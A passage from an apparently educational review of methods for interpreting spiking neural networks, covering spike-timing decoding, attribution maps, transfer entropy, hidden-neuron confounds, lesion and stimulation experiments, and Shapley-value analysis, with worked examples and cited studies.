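Narrower time bins don't help a linear decoder much, because at any given time, each neuron is about as likely to spike under one stimulus as under the other. Only the timing of the two neurons' spikes relative to each other differs. The decoder needs a feature that depends on both neurons, such as the product of their spike counts in the same narrow bin.

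A spiking neuron can do this easily. If both neurons excite the earlier coincidence detector, with weights of 0.6, a threshold of 1.0, a time constant of 5 milliseconds and no delays, the detector fires five times under stimulus A and not at all under stimulus B. A spike-count decoder could therefore distinguish the stimuli from the detector's activity, but not from that of the two input neurons.

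Networks can learn to use such coincidences. Yu and colleagues gave a network 60 input neurons in three groups of 20. In each short time window, two groups were either both active or both nearly silent, while the third did the opposite. The network had to identify the matching pair. Groups switched states at random, and the total number of spikes was balanced, so counting spikes over the whole trial gave only chance accuracy (33.3%). A network with three spiking neurons in its middle layer was almost always right. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) describes a simpler task in which two inputs each fire once, either early or late, and the network has to tell whether they fired at the same time.

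### Following the whole population

A population trajectory describes the activity of many neurons with a few numbers. At any moment, the firing rates of 1,000 neurons define a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the point moves as the rates change. Researchers usually smooth the spikes into rates, then use principal component analysis to find the two or three directions in which the point moves most, so they can plot its path.

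Such plots can reveal how a network works. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 networks to add up a noisy signal, and all of them stored the total as a position along a line. This would be very hard to see from individual neurons.

However, the directions with the most movement need not matter most to behaviour. Suppose 99 neurons fire up to 10 spikes per second faster when a robot speeds up, while one neuron fires 5 spikes per second faster before a left turn. The first component will mostly show speed, and the turn could be invisible in a plot of that component alone. Researchers can instead choose directions that separate left turns from right turns, then test them on held-out trials. Smoothing can also remove information. Averaging over 50 milliseconds will give the two stimuli in the synchrony example almost the same path.

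### Which inputs drove the answer?

An attribution map gives each pixel or input spike a score for its contribution to the network's answer. *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks* (Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch, 2023) compares several ways of making these maps. It uses one network that classified small greyscale photographs with 63% accuracy and another that recognised hand gestures with 81.4% accuracy. Each pixel of a photograph became one spike, whose timing depended on the pixel's brightness. A camera that registers changes in brightness recorded the gestures directly as spikes.

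Their simplest method uses a surrogate gradient to estimate how adding or removing each input spike would change the number of spikes from the winning output neuron. Because a gradient describes only small changes, they also used integrated gradients, which combine gradients from many steps between a blank input and the real one.

They compared these with the spike activation map, an earlier method that needs no gradients. It gives high scores to neurons that fire several times in quick succession, then shows which parts of the image those neurons correspond to. The map doesn't depend on the network's answer, so it shows where activity was strong, whether or not that activity supported the answer.

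To test the maps, the researchers removed input spikes in order of score, highest first, and measured how quickly the network's performance fell. They also started from an empty input and added spikes in the same order. For the photographs, they ran these tests on 600 images that the network had classified correctly.

Strong activity is an unreliable sign of importance. On the photographs, the spike activation map did worse than choosing spikes at random, while a reversed map, which ranked the least active regions first, did better than random. Bitar and colleagues suggest that strong activity may have been suppressing parts of the input, but they didn't test this. On the gestures, the original map did better than the reversed one.

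Integrated gradients did better. Adding the highest-scoring 5% of spikes raised accuracy on the photographs to about 50%. For the gestures, changing fewer than 5% of the possible spike locations was enough to destroy or restore the original answer. Most possible locations are empty in such recordings, so the changes may have amounted to a much larger share of the actual spikes.

Removing part of an image in these tests creates an input unlike any in training, so the network may fail because the image is unfamiliar rather than because important information is missing. The best background was black for the removal test and grey for the insertion test. The researchers used both tests, which makes it less likely that one artificial background determines the result.

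Speed also matters when there are many answers to explain. The simple gradient took about 26 milliseconds per image, integrated gradients 1.5 seconds and the spike activation map 8.4 seconds. LIME, which treats the network as a black box and repeatedly alters the image, took about 50 seconds. The slow black-box methods were still good at finding important pixels.

### What excites a unit most

Feature visualisation is a search for the input that most strongly activates a neuron or group of neurons. A researcher can look through a collection of images for those that produce the strongest responses, or start with noise and adjust it until the response stops growing.

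De Laet, Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues (2025), in *SVEBI*, searched existing images. Their larger network had 16 convolutional layers and recognised 50 kinds of animals with 89.83% accuracy. Its neurons form filters, groups that look for the same pattern at different positions in the image. The researchers averaged each filter's activity over the 25 time steps for which the network saw an image. They then looked for a small set of filters whose activity predicted the network's answers, by minimising

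‖XᵀW − Lᵀ‖²

Here X contains the filters' responses to the training images, L contains the network's answers, and W contains weights that measure how strongly each filter predicts each animal. A limit on the total size of the weights for each animal forces most of them to zero. In the animal network, 318 of the selected filters were in the last convolutional layer, far more than in any other.

For each selected filter, the researchers took the 100 images that excited it most, cropped them around the point of strongest response, and averaged the crops. Some averages for animals with patterned fur showed stripes or spots, and one for the ox showed a horned head. Some for polar bears and dolphins showed the animal's surroundings instead. This suggests that the network partly recognises these animals by their background, which its accuracy alone wouldn't reveal.

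Silencing the selected filters reduced accuracy more than silencing the same number of random ones, so the selected filters contributed to the answers rather than just correlating with them. The researchers also combined the filters' activity into attribution maps and compared them with Bitar and colleagues' gradient methods.

| Method | Digits: adding pixels | Digits: removing pixels | Animals: adding pixels | Animals: removing pixels |
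|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Selected filters | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.20 |

The scores summarise accuracy over the whole test, so higher is better when adding pixels and lower is better when removing them. The selected filters did best when adding pixels, and integrated gradients did best when removing them. De Laet and colleagues think this is because the filter maps highlight whole patches, which help in recognising an animal, while the gradient maps pick out scattered pixels, and removing those damages more of the image. The results don't clearly favour one kind of map for every purpose.

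Because this method averages over time, it also can't detect a filter that conveys information only through spike timing. It would treat the two stimuli in the synchrony example as identical. De Laet and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest weighting some time steps more than others, but that alone wouldn't recover which neurons fired together.

### Neurons that fire together

*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) looks at groups of neurons instead of single neurons. The researchers recorded a sample of about 8,000 neurons per layer in a spiking network with 11.2 million parameters while it classified 10,000 photographs into 100 classes with 72.18% accuracy. They showed it each photograph for four time steps, so each neuron's recording had 40,000 steps.

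For each neuron, the researchers looked for neurons in the previous layer that fired at the same steps more often than expected by chance. They estimated chance by shifting each recording in time by a random amount and wrapping the end around to the beginning. This preserves each neuron's firing pattern but breaks its alignment with the others. They repeated this 150 times and kept only correlations more than four standard deviations above the average for the shifted recordings. About 7.8% of neuron pairs between the first two layers tested met this threshold, as did 13.9% of pairs between the last two.

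The neurons that passed formed the receiving neuron's functional ensemble. A typical receiving neuron rarely fired until roughly 5–16% of its ensemble fired at once, after which its chance of firing rose steeply. Such large events were rare, but neurons in the last layer reliably indicated the class of the photograph only during them, so averaging over all time steps could easily have hidden the signal. Which members of the ensemble fired made little difference. Classifiers given the identities of the neurons that fired predicted the receiving neuron's spikes only slightly better than classifiers given the number that fired.

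The evidence for this simple rule is weaker in the middle of the network. In one analysis, researchers checked whether the rule stayed the same across four batches of images, leaving out neurons it didn't fit well. They left out only 11 neurons in the last layer but 5,946 in a middle one, which was most of the sample. They had also used the full set of images to choose the ensembles, so the four batches were not completely new data.

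As another control, the researchers shuffled the network's weights within each layer. In the early and middle layers, the proportion of significantly correlated pairs hardly changed, so finding many correlations is not evidence of learning. The steep responses disappeared, and the deeper layers no longer formed ensembles. However, shuffling also silenced most of the neurons, leaving fewer than 10% active in some layers. Some ensembles may have disappeared because there was too little firing to detect them.

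### Whose past predicts whose spikes

Correlation between two neurons has no direction. Transfer entropy adds one by measuring how much neuron J's past helps to predict neuron I's next spike, beyond what I's own past already reveals:

TE(J→I) = H(I now | I before) − H(I now | I before, J before)

Here H is the average uncertainty, in bits, about whether I fires, given the information after the vertical bar. "I before" is whether I fired one step earlier, and "J before" is whether J fired a chosen number of steps earlier. Suppose neuron I fires at random in half of all time steps, and J always fires one step before I and at no other time. I's past leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether it fires next. Knowing whether J fired one step earlier removes that uncertainty, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit. If J is unrelated to I, the transfer entropy is 0.

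Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo (2017), in *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters*, applied this to a simulated agent that moves sideways as objects fall towards it. Seven distance sensors fed three fully connected spiking neurons, which drove two motors. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted this network until the agent caught circles and avoided lines, and the best agent scored 97.8%.

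The researchers calculated the transfer entropy between the three neurons in each of 48 trials, half with circles and half with lines. They then grouped the trials by similarity, without using the object's shape. The trials fell into two groups, one with all the circles and one with all the lines. The synapses were the same in every trial, so the weights alone could not have shown this difference.

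The third neuron never fired when the agent avoided a line, so its connections to the others carried no measurable information in those trials. That alone could explain much of the separation. Among all the agents the researchers evolved, those with the clearest separation performed well, but some agents that scored at least 90% had no separation. Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo claim only a correlation between separation and performance.

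Transfer entropy can also suggest an influence where none exists. If a third neuron excites J after 1 millisecond and I after 3, J's past will help predict I's spikes even though J has no effect on I. Including the third neuron's past in the calculation can correct this, but only if the researcher recorded that neuron.

The agent's third neuron also shows why a recording can't capture everything a network does. It became active when a circle was near and the agent was making its final adjustments. Someone who had recorded only trials with lines would have concluded that it did nothing. Recording more situations helps, but choosing them raises the same difficulties as choosing test inputs for behavioural probing.

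Recording only spikes can also miss part of the network state. In Diaz and Hesse's network, the memory of a cue was stored in temporary changes to the synapses. A decoder trained on the membrane potentials late in the delay should detect almost no trace of the cue, although the network still responds correctly. Researchers can record the synaptic states too in a simulation, but this is much harder in a living brain.

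### Information that the network ignores

A decoder may accurately recover information that has no effect on behaviour. Suppose a robot drives towards lamps of any colour, and one neuron in its network fires whenever the lamp is red and never otherwise. A decoder can tell perfectly from this neuron whether the lamp is red. But if all the neuron's outgoing weights are zero, the robot will behave the same way without it.

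Unused information is probably common, because an input usually contains much more than the task requires. In Dikmen's speech network, some changes altered the activity of the final block of neurons but not the recognised word, and a decoder could in principle detect some of those changes too.

A researcher can look for evidence that the network uses the decoded information by comparing the decoder's mistakes with the network's. If the robot needs the colour to choose a direction, it should tend to turn the wrong way in trials where the decoder reads the wrong colour from its neurons. Matching mistakes are better evidence than high decoding accuracy, but they could have a common cause. A dim lamp might confuse both the colour neuron and a separate group of neurons that steers the robot. To find out whether the colour neuron matters, the researcher has to intervene by changing its activity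 while keeping the lamp the same.

A decoder's failure is equally inconclusive. In the synchrony example, the spike-count decoder could not use the two neurons' activity to tell the stimuli apart, but a single downstream neuron could.

### Neurons that nobody recorded

Many researchers try to infer a network's connections from its spikes by fitting a model in which each neuron's firing depends on the recent spikes of the others. If some neurons are missing from the recording, their effects appear in the model as effects of the recorded neurons. Brinkman and colleagues show that the inferred connection between two recorded neurons is approximately the true connection plus the effects of all paths from one to the other through unrecorded neurons.

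Recording only a few neurons in a network can make unconnected neurons appear connected. In one simulated network of 1,000 neurons, the three recorded neurons appeared to influence one another even where no synapse joined them. They also appeared to influence their own later firing, because signals returned to them through the rest of the network.

Different circuits can also produce the same inferred connection. In one of Brinkman and colleagues' examples, a hidden inhibitory neuron becomes less likely to fire after each of its own spikes. In another, the hidden neuron lacks this property, but a second hidden neuron inhibits it. The measured effect of one recorded neuron on the other is nearly identical in the two circuits, so a researcher would need a great deal of data to tell them apart.

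Recording more neurons reduces the error only slowly. In a random network with strong synapses, the typical error is roughly proportional to √(1 − f), where f is the fraction of neurons recorded. Recording half the neurons leaves about 71% of the error, and recording 90% leaves about 32%. Only the fraction matters, so recording 1,000 neurons out of a million is no better than recording 10 out of 10,000. These estimates assume the researcher measures the apparent connections perfectly, and real statistical fits may add error. The error from unrecorded neurons is small in a large network with weak synapses, and it disappears in a simulation if the researcher records everything.

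Missing neurons may not prevent good predictions. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, fitted recordings from mice and worms with a model that predicts whether a neuron is active from

P(active) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's indicate whether other neurons are active, the w's are inferred weights, b sets how active the neuron is without input from the others, and σ turns the total into a probability. The model has no terms for combinations of inputs. In a recording of 1,485 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus, a typical neuron needed 214 of the others as inputs, and the model then explained more than 90% of the variability in its activity. In the visual cortex, it explained about 91% with 108 inputs. In the worm *C. elegans*, it explained 62% with only five.

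This is good evidence that a partial recording can contain most of the information needed to predict a recorded neuron's activity. But the inferred weights don't necessarily represent synapses. Lynn warns that they may reflect unrecorded neurons or chemical signals outside the synapses, although they share some features with real synaptic connections, such as sparsity.

The model also can't represent a neuron that computes the exclusive or of two inputs, because neither input predicts the output on its own. Lynn finds that such combinations account for little of the activity in these recordings. But the hippocampus data use time windows of 30 milliseconds, so spikes 10 milliseconds apart often count as simultaneous. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a neuron depends on the kind of precise timing in the synchrony example.

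### Explaining a stand-in

Many tools for explaining neural networks need smooth, continuous activity. One workaround is to build a non-spiking copy and explain the copy instead. But the explanation may describe how the copy works rather than how the original does.

Jung (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods for Spiking Neural Networks*, made a non-spiking copy of a spiking network that detects malicious internet traffic. The copy uses the weights the spiking network learned, but its neurons produce continuous values instead of spikes. Jung then used SHAP, which estimates how much each input feature contributes to an answer by comparing answers across many combinations of features. The copy's accuracy was between 73% and 87%, depending on how the labels were represented as numbers.

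Jung compared the resulting feature rankings with those from a conventional network that was trained on the same data and classified all the test traffic correctly. In both, the most important feature was "Inbound", which indicates the direction of the traffic, and most of the other leading features were the same. Jung takes this as support for using the copy to interpret the spiking network.

This comparison shows that two non-spiking networks rely on similar features. If "Inbound" is a very good clue to an attack, almost any network that learns the task should use it, so the agreement may reflect the data more than the spiking network. More accurate copies didn't consistently agree more with the conventional network either. The most accurate copy's feature ranking differed most from the conventional network's, while the least accurate copy put eight features in exactly the same positions.

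A stand-in derived directly from the original network, as Jung's is, is more convincing than a separate model trained to imitate the network's answers. Jung also reports that the stand-in reproduced the spiking network's behaviour and maintained its performance. Replacing spikes with continuous rates probably loses little here, because the features of each traffic record stay constant while the network processes them. In the synchrony example, the same replacement would remove the only difference between the stimuli.

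The most useful check is to compare the copy's answers with the spiking network's on the same inputs, one answer at a time. If "Inbound" appears important in the copy, changing that feature should alter both networks' answers in the same way. SHAP needs only inputs and outputs, so a researcher could also apply it directly to the spiking network and compare the two rankings. This would take more computation, but it would test the explanation on the spiking network itself.

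## How can one test which parts of a network cause a behaviour?

An intervention is a change to part of a network, made to see whether the behaviour changes. Interventions are much easier in a simulation than in an animal, because a researcher can run two copies from the same saved state, change only one, and attribute any difference between them to the change.

### Silencing, stimulating, replacing and restoring

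A robot might learn to approach red lamps and avoid blue ones, and a neuron in its network might fire only when the lamp is red.

The simplest intervention is to silence the neuron by blocking its spikes. If the robot stops approaching red lamps, it needs the neuron, at least in the situations tested. But the spikes may only keep the neurons that drive the wheels close to their thresholds, without supplying information about colour. To check this, the researcher can replace the spikes with random ones at the same average rate, which preserves the average input to the wheel neurons but removes the information. If the robot still fails, the timing of the spikes matters, not only their average rate.

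Silencing one part of a network can also disturb other parts. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' singing at once, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden loss disrupts other circuits that can function without the region in the long run. A spiking network with plasticity switched on might recover too, so its behaviour is worth testing both immediately after silencing and later.

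Stimulating the neuron means making it fire when it otherwise wouldn't. If the robot then approaches a blue lamp, the neuron's firing is sufficient for approach, given the rest of the network. The result may depend on background activity, as it did for the steering neuron in the simulated fly. The researcher should also use firing rates that the neuron normally reaches, because a strong enough burst in almost any neuron might move the wheels.

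To replace a group's activity, the researcher records its spikes in a trial with a red lamp and replays them in a trial with a blue one. If the robot approaches the blue lamp, the group's activity determines how it responds to colour. Replaying spikes from another trial with a blue lamp should change nothing. Shuffling the replayed spikes in time, while keeping their number the same, shows whether their timing matters. (Di Paolo's exchange of frozen weights was a replacement experiment with weights instead of activity.)

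Finally, the researcher can restore a part after damaging it. In a simulation, undoing all the damage always brings the behaviour back, so the researcher learns nothing from it. Restoring only some of what was lost is more useful. If the silenced neuron had ten outgoing synapses, and restoring one is enough for the robot to approach red lamps again, the robot doesn't need the other nine for this. Minnick and colleagues did something similar when they gave a rewired fly a normal approach score.

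| Intervention | Result | What it shows | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Behaviour stops | The part is needed in these conditions | Silence other neurons that fire as often |
| Stimulate | Behaviour appears | The part is sufficient, given the rest of the network | Stimulate other neurons equally strongly |
| Replace | Behaviour matches the replayed trial | The activity determines the behaviour | Replay a trial with the same input |
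| Restore | Behaviour returns | The damaged network lacked only this part | Restore a different part of the same size |

If intervening on a part of the network only makes the robot reach the lamp a little later, that part is involved in the behaviour, but the test doesn't show that it is necessary or sufficient.

### Random groups that fire as much

Suppose an activity readout picks out 20 neurons from a network of 1,000, and silencing them stops the robot from finding the lamp. If each of these neurons fires 40 times a second and the average neuron fires five times, silencing them removes 800 spikes a second, whereas silencing 20 random neurons removes only about 100. The robot may have failed simply because the network lost so much activity.

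A fairer comparison uses random groups of 20 neurons with firing rates similar to those of the selected group, preferably from the same layer and with a similar number of outgoing connections. Suppose the researcher silences 200 such groups and none has as large an effect as the selected group. If the selected group were no different from the random ones, the chance of this result would be about 0.5%.

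It also helps to measure a second behaviour. If the robot starts bumping into walls as well as missing the lamp, the silencing may have damaged its driving in general. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part affects only the first behaviour and damage to another affects only the second.

Testing several behaviours can also reveal how a network works. Chen and colleagues describe Randall Beer and colleagues' simulated insect, which could walk at different speeds. Damaging parts of its controller showed that the controller could generate fast gaits internally, while slower gaits depended more on sensory input.

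### When parts can stand in for each other

Suppose the robot turns left whenever at least two of three neurons fire. Silencing any one of them has no effect, just as removing one of three synapses had no effect on whether a neuron reached its threshold. A researcher who silences one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the three matters, although the robot can't turn left without them.

Hu and colleagues describe similar compensation in language models. When researchers remove one of a model's attention heads, which pass information between words, later parts of the model can partly make up for the loss. The amount of compensation varies with the input.

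In 2003, Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues questioned in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* whether damaging one part at a time was adequate even for simple neural systems. In 2004, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues proposed in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of cooperation.

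To calculate it, imagine silencing all the parts and then restoring them one at a time in a random order. Each part's contribution is the change in performance when it returns. Its Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all possible orders:

φ_i = (1/N!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here N is the number of parts, the sum runs over all N! orders, S is the set of parts restored before part i, and v(S) is the network's performance when only the parts in S work.

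For the three neurons, let v be 1 if the robot can turn left and 0 if it can't. In any order, restoring the first neuron leaves v at 0, restoring the second raises it to 1, and restoring the third leaves it at 1. Each neuron is second in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/6, or one third.

The parts' values add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and one with every part silenced. A part that never makes a difference gets zero, and two interchangeable parts get the same value. If the robot instead needs neuron A together with either B or C, A gets two thirds, and B and C get one sixth each. Silencing one neuron at a time would suggest that only A matters.

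But the Shapley value doesn't show how the parts work together. Three interchangeable neurons always get one third each, whether the robot needs one, two or all three of them. An extension of the method calculates the interaction between two neurons by treating the pair as a single part, calculating its Shapley value, and subtracting the value that each neuron has when the other is silenced.

| Neurons needed | Effect of silencing one | Shapley value of each | Interaction of each pair |
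|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | None | 1/3 | −1/2 |
| Any two of three | None | 1/3 | 0 |
| All three | Behaviour stops | 1/3 | +1/2 |

A negative interaction means the neurons can replace each other, and a positive one means they need each other. If any two neurons in a group are enough to produce the behaviour, both are true and the effects cancel out. An interaction of zero therefore doesn't prove that two neurons work independently.

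### Sampling instead of testing everything

An exact calculation for N parts requires testing 2^N combinations, because each part can be either working or silenced. That is 8 combinations for three neurons, 1,024 for ten, and about 2.3 × 10^15 for 51 connections. At one test per second, the 51-connection case would take about 71 million years.

Researchers therefore estimate the Shapley value from a random sample of orders. In the example with three neurons, each order gives a contribution of 0 or 1, and the average over 1,000 random orders has a standard error of about 0.015. For 51 connections, 1,000 orders require testing at most about 51,000 different combinations. The error depends on how much a part's contribution varies between orders, so a network with complicated interactions may need a larger sample.

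When experiments are expensive, researchers can run some of them and use a statistical model to predict the results of the rest. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, did this with data from earlier experiments in which a laser had destroyed sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Eight pairs of neurons can be intact or destroyed in 256 combinations. The researchers had results for only 31 of these and used their model to predict the others. On experiments left out of the fitting, the model explained between 65% and 80% of the variation, depending on the chemical the worms were seeking.

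The ASE pair contributed most to finding each of the four chemicals analysed. The ASH pair had a negative value, so on average the worms did better without it. This result is plausible because other experiments have shown that ASH helps worms avoid toxic chemicals. Still, the results for most of the combinations behind these values are the model's predictions, and the average is reliable only if the model's errors tend to cancel out.

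Researchers still use the method to study human brains. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies it to 150 brain areas.

### A spiking network that counts to seven

The most relevant example for spiking networks is *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents* (2006), in which Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin evolved simulated agents that searched a grid for food and avoided poison. To eat, an agent had to stand still on the food for an exact number of steps and close its mouth on the last one. Its controller had five sensory inputs and ten neurons, with 100 synapses between the neurons.

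The researchers calculated each neuron's contribution from all 1,024 combinations and estimated the synapses' contributions from a sample. They randomised the firing of the sending neurons while keeping the average rate the same, instead of silencing parts of the network. To study the synapses involved in counting, they randomised firing only while the agent stood on food, so the rest of its search for food remained intact.

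In one agent that had to wait seven steps, only four of the ten neurons took part in counting. The researchers say it is almost impossible to find this group by inspecting the network. After finding it, they could work out the mechanism from the neurons' activity and the signs of their synapses.

Food excites neuron 4, which excites neuron 7. Neuron 7 follows the rule

V(t) = 0.43 V(t − 1) + input

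and fires when V exceeds 0.05. If its input is 0.03 at every step, for example, V rises from 0 to 0.030, 0.043, 0.048 and 0.051, so the neuron fires on the fourth step. In the agent, neuron 7 builds up potential from the third step and fires on the sixth. Its spike suppresses neuron 4, which closes the agent's mouth on the seventh step. Neuron 4 also stops inhibiting the neuron for forward movement, so the agent eats and moves on.

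Saggie, Keinan and Ruppin's *Spikes that count* (2004), an earlier version of this research, includes a more specific test. The researchers set the factor of 0.43 to zero, so that neuron 7 still responded to its current input but no longer retained earlier input. The agent could no longer eat, even though this memory had affected the neuron's firing in only about 3% of the agent's steps. Memory had a much greater effect on the firing of neurons 5 and 8, but removing it from them had little effect on behaviour. How much memory changed a neuron's firing was therefore a poor guide to how much that memory mattered for behaviour.

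### Removing a second connection repairs the damage

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compared single and multiple lesions in a non-spiking network that had evolved to play Space Invaders. The network had 19 neurons and 51 connections. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for a person. Its score fell to 129 when the researchers shuffled its weights.

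Removing one neuron's connection to itself did more damage than removing any other single connection. But removing the whole neuron, including this connection and ten others, did no harm.

The neuron represented the action of doing nothing. One input excited it, and an inhibitory connection to itself kept its activity low. Without this inhibition, the neuron became so active that the player often did nothing and lost points. Removing the exciting input as well brought the score back up. Neuroscientists have seen similar effects in cats and people, where a second injury can partly or completely reverse the effects of the first.

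The Shapley analysis gave the neuron's connection to itself a high value and the excitatory input a negative one. Removing that input alone had done almost nothing, because the inhibition normally cancelled its effect. The two connections also had the strongest positive interaction of any pair.

Single lesions that changed the correlations between neurons more also tended to lower the score more. Recordings of activity would therefore have appeared to agree with the single-lesion results, and would not have corrected them. The Shapley values had no such relationship with the change in correlations.

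Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give a biased picture. However, their analysis ranked the "do nothing" neuron as the most important, even though removing it from the intact network was harmless. The Shapley value averages a part's contribution over many damaged networks. Parts are restored in random order, so on average half of the others are still missing when a given part returns. The Shapley value therefore measures something different from the effect of one neuron failing, for which a single lesion is the right test.

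The Shapley value also sums up a part's contribution to the whole behaviour in one number, so it can't show when the part contributes, as *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* points out. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues partly avoided this problem by disturbing the network only during counting.

### Could neuroscientists understand a computer chip?

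These networks are small enough that researchers could eventually work out how they function. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

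The researchers disabled the transistors one at a time. In 1,565 cases this made no difference, and in 1,560 it stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game. No transistor is specialised for a game, even though a "Donkey Kong transistor" and a "Space Invaders transistor" would form a perfect double dissociation. The transistors perform simple operations, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game happened to need during start-up and another did not.

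Other standard analyses did little better:

- The activity of some transistors was strongly related to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, though the transistors had no direct role in setting it.
- Granger causality, a method similar to transfer entropy, found some real connections. But in Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, on the registers, which store other values.
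- Reducing all the activity to six components recovered the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but not how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording also had a complete map of the chip's wiring. They could use it to simulate the chip perfectly, but available methods could not derive an explanation of how the chip works from it. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) notes that researchers can likewise simulate artificial neural networks completely without understanding them.

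The study does not show that these methods always fail. It covered only the chip starting up games, and Jonas and Kording say that lesions might have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. The comparison with a trained network is also imperfect, because training usually changes the network itself, while the chip stays the same for every game and reads each game's program from memory. It is therefore not surprising that the transistors contain nothing specific to Donkey Kong.

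Fakhar and Hilgetag see the study as evidence against damaging one part at a time. Damaging several transistors at once could reveal which ones replace or depend on one another, but a list of Shapley values still wouldn't identify a group of transistors as an adder.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Tyler Benster points out that Jonas and Kording did not try stimulation. A researcher could identify logic gates by controlling the inputs to a few transistors and measuring the output, then identify larger circuits made from those gates. This would probably work for the chip they studied, but Benster acknowledges that nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has a similar hierarchy.

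Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that trained networks are a better test of neuroscience methods than a chip because they share more properties with brains. Researchers also don't know in advance how a trained network works, so they can't steer the analysis towards the expected answer. Lindsay proposes judging a method by using its results to form a hypothesis, then testing that hypothesis with new experiments on the same network.

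### From a causal effect to an explanation

Hu and colleagues argue that research on the inner workings of neural networks needs explicit rules for what each kind of evidence can establish. Their paper proposes principles rather than testing them in an experiment. They ask researchers to distinguish information that a network contains from information it uses, and to separate three claims about its parts:

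- A particular part affects the behaviour.
- The part performs a particular operation.
- Several parts work together in a particular way.

They also warn that the result may depend on the measurement method, and that single neurons may be the wrong level of explanation. For example, an explanation in terms of groups of neurons may hold for several networks even if the roles of individual neurons differ.

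An experiment on mice shows how interventions can reveal the way parts of a network work together. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neural activity in an area present in both halves of its brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced this area in one half, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced it in both halves, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. These results suggest that each half can maintain the plan and help restore it in the other. Silencing only one half would not have ruled out the possibility that each half can restore the plan on its own.

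In a spiking network that steers a robot towards a lamp, one group of neurons might respond to light on the left and speed up the right wheel, while another responds to light on the right and speeds up the left wheel. Alternatively, both groups might only signal that a lamp is on, while other neurons choose the direction. Silencing the first group could make the robot miss the lamp under either explanation. But if the lamp is straight ahead, the robot should veer right under the first explanation and show no consistent turn under the second. The direction of the robot's error therefore helps distinguish the explanations more than the drop in performance does.

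No fixed number of such tests is enough to prove an explanation. A reasonable standard is that it should correctly predict the results of interventions the researcher hadn't tried when proposing it, and do so better than rival explanations. For a spiking network, these interventions should include changing spike timing while preserving firing rates, and lesioning several parts together in case one can compensate for the loss of another. The tests should also start from several network states, since the same neurons may have different effects in each.

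A demanding final test would replace the two groups with a short program that compares the light on the left and right and produces the spikes the explanation predicts. If the robot then behaved normally in new arenas, the explanation would have captured what the groups contribute to steering there. Jonas and Kording mention a similar standard, by which we understand a brain region if we can describe it accurately enough to replace it with an artificial part.

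Saggie-Wexler and colleagues' explanation of counting meets part of this standard. They identified the neurons involved and their roles, and their explanation correctly implies that the agent can't eat if neuron 7 loses its memory. But it applies to one agent with ten neurons, and other agents could count differently. When the researchers evolved a series of agents to wait progressively longer, those that waited three to nine steps counted with one neuron that accumulated potential and one that did not. In agents that waited ten steps or more, both neurons accumulated potential.
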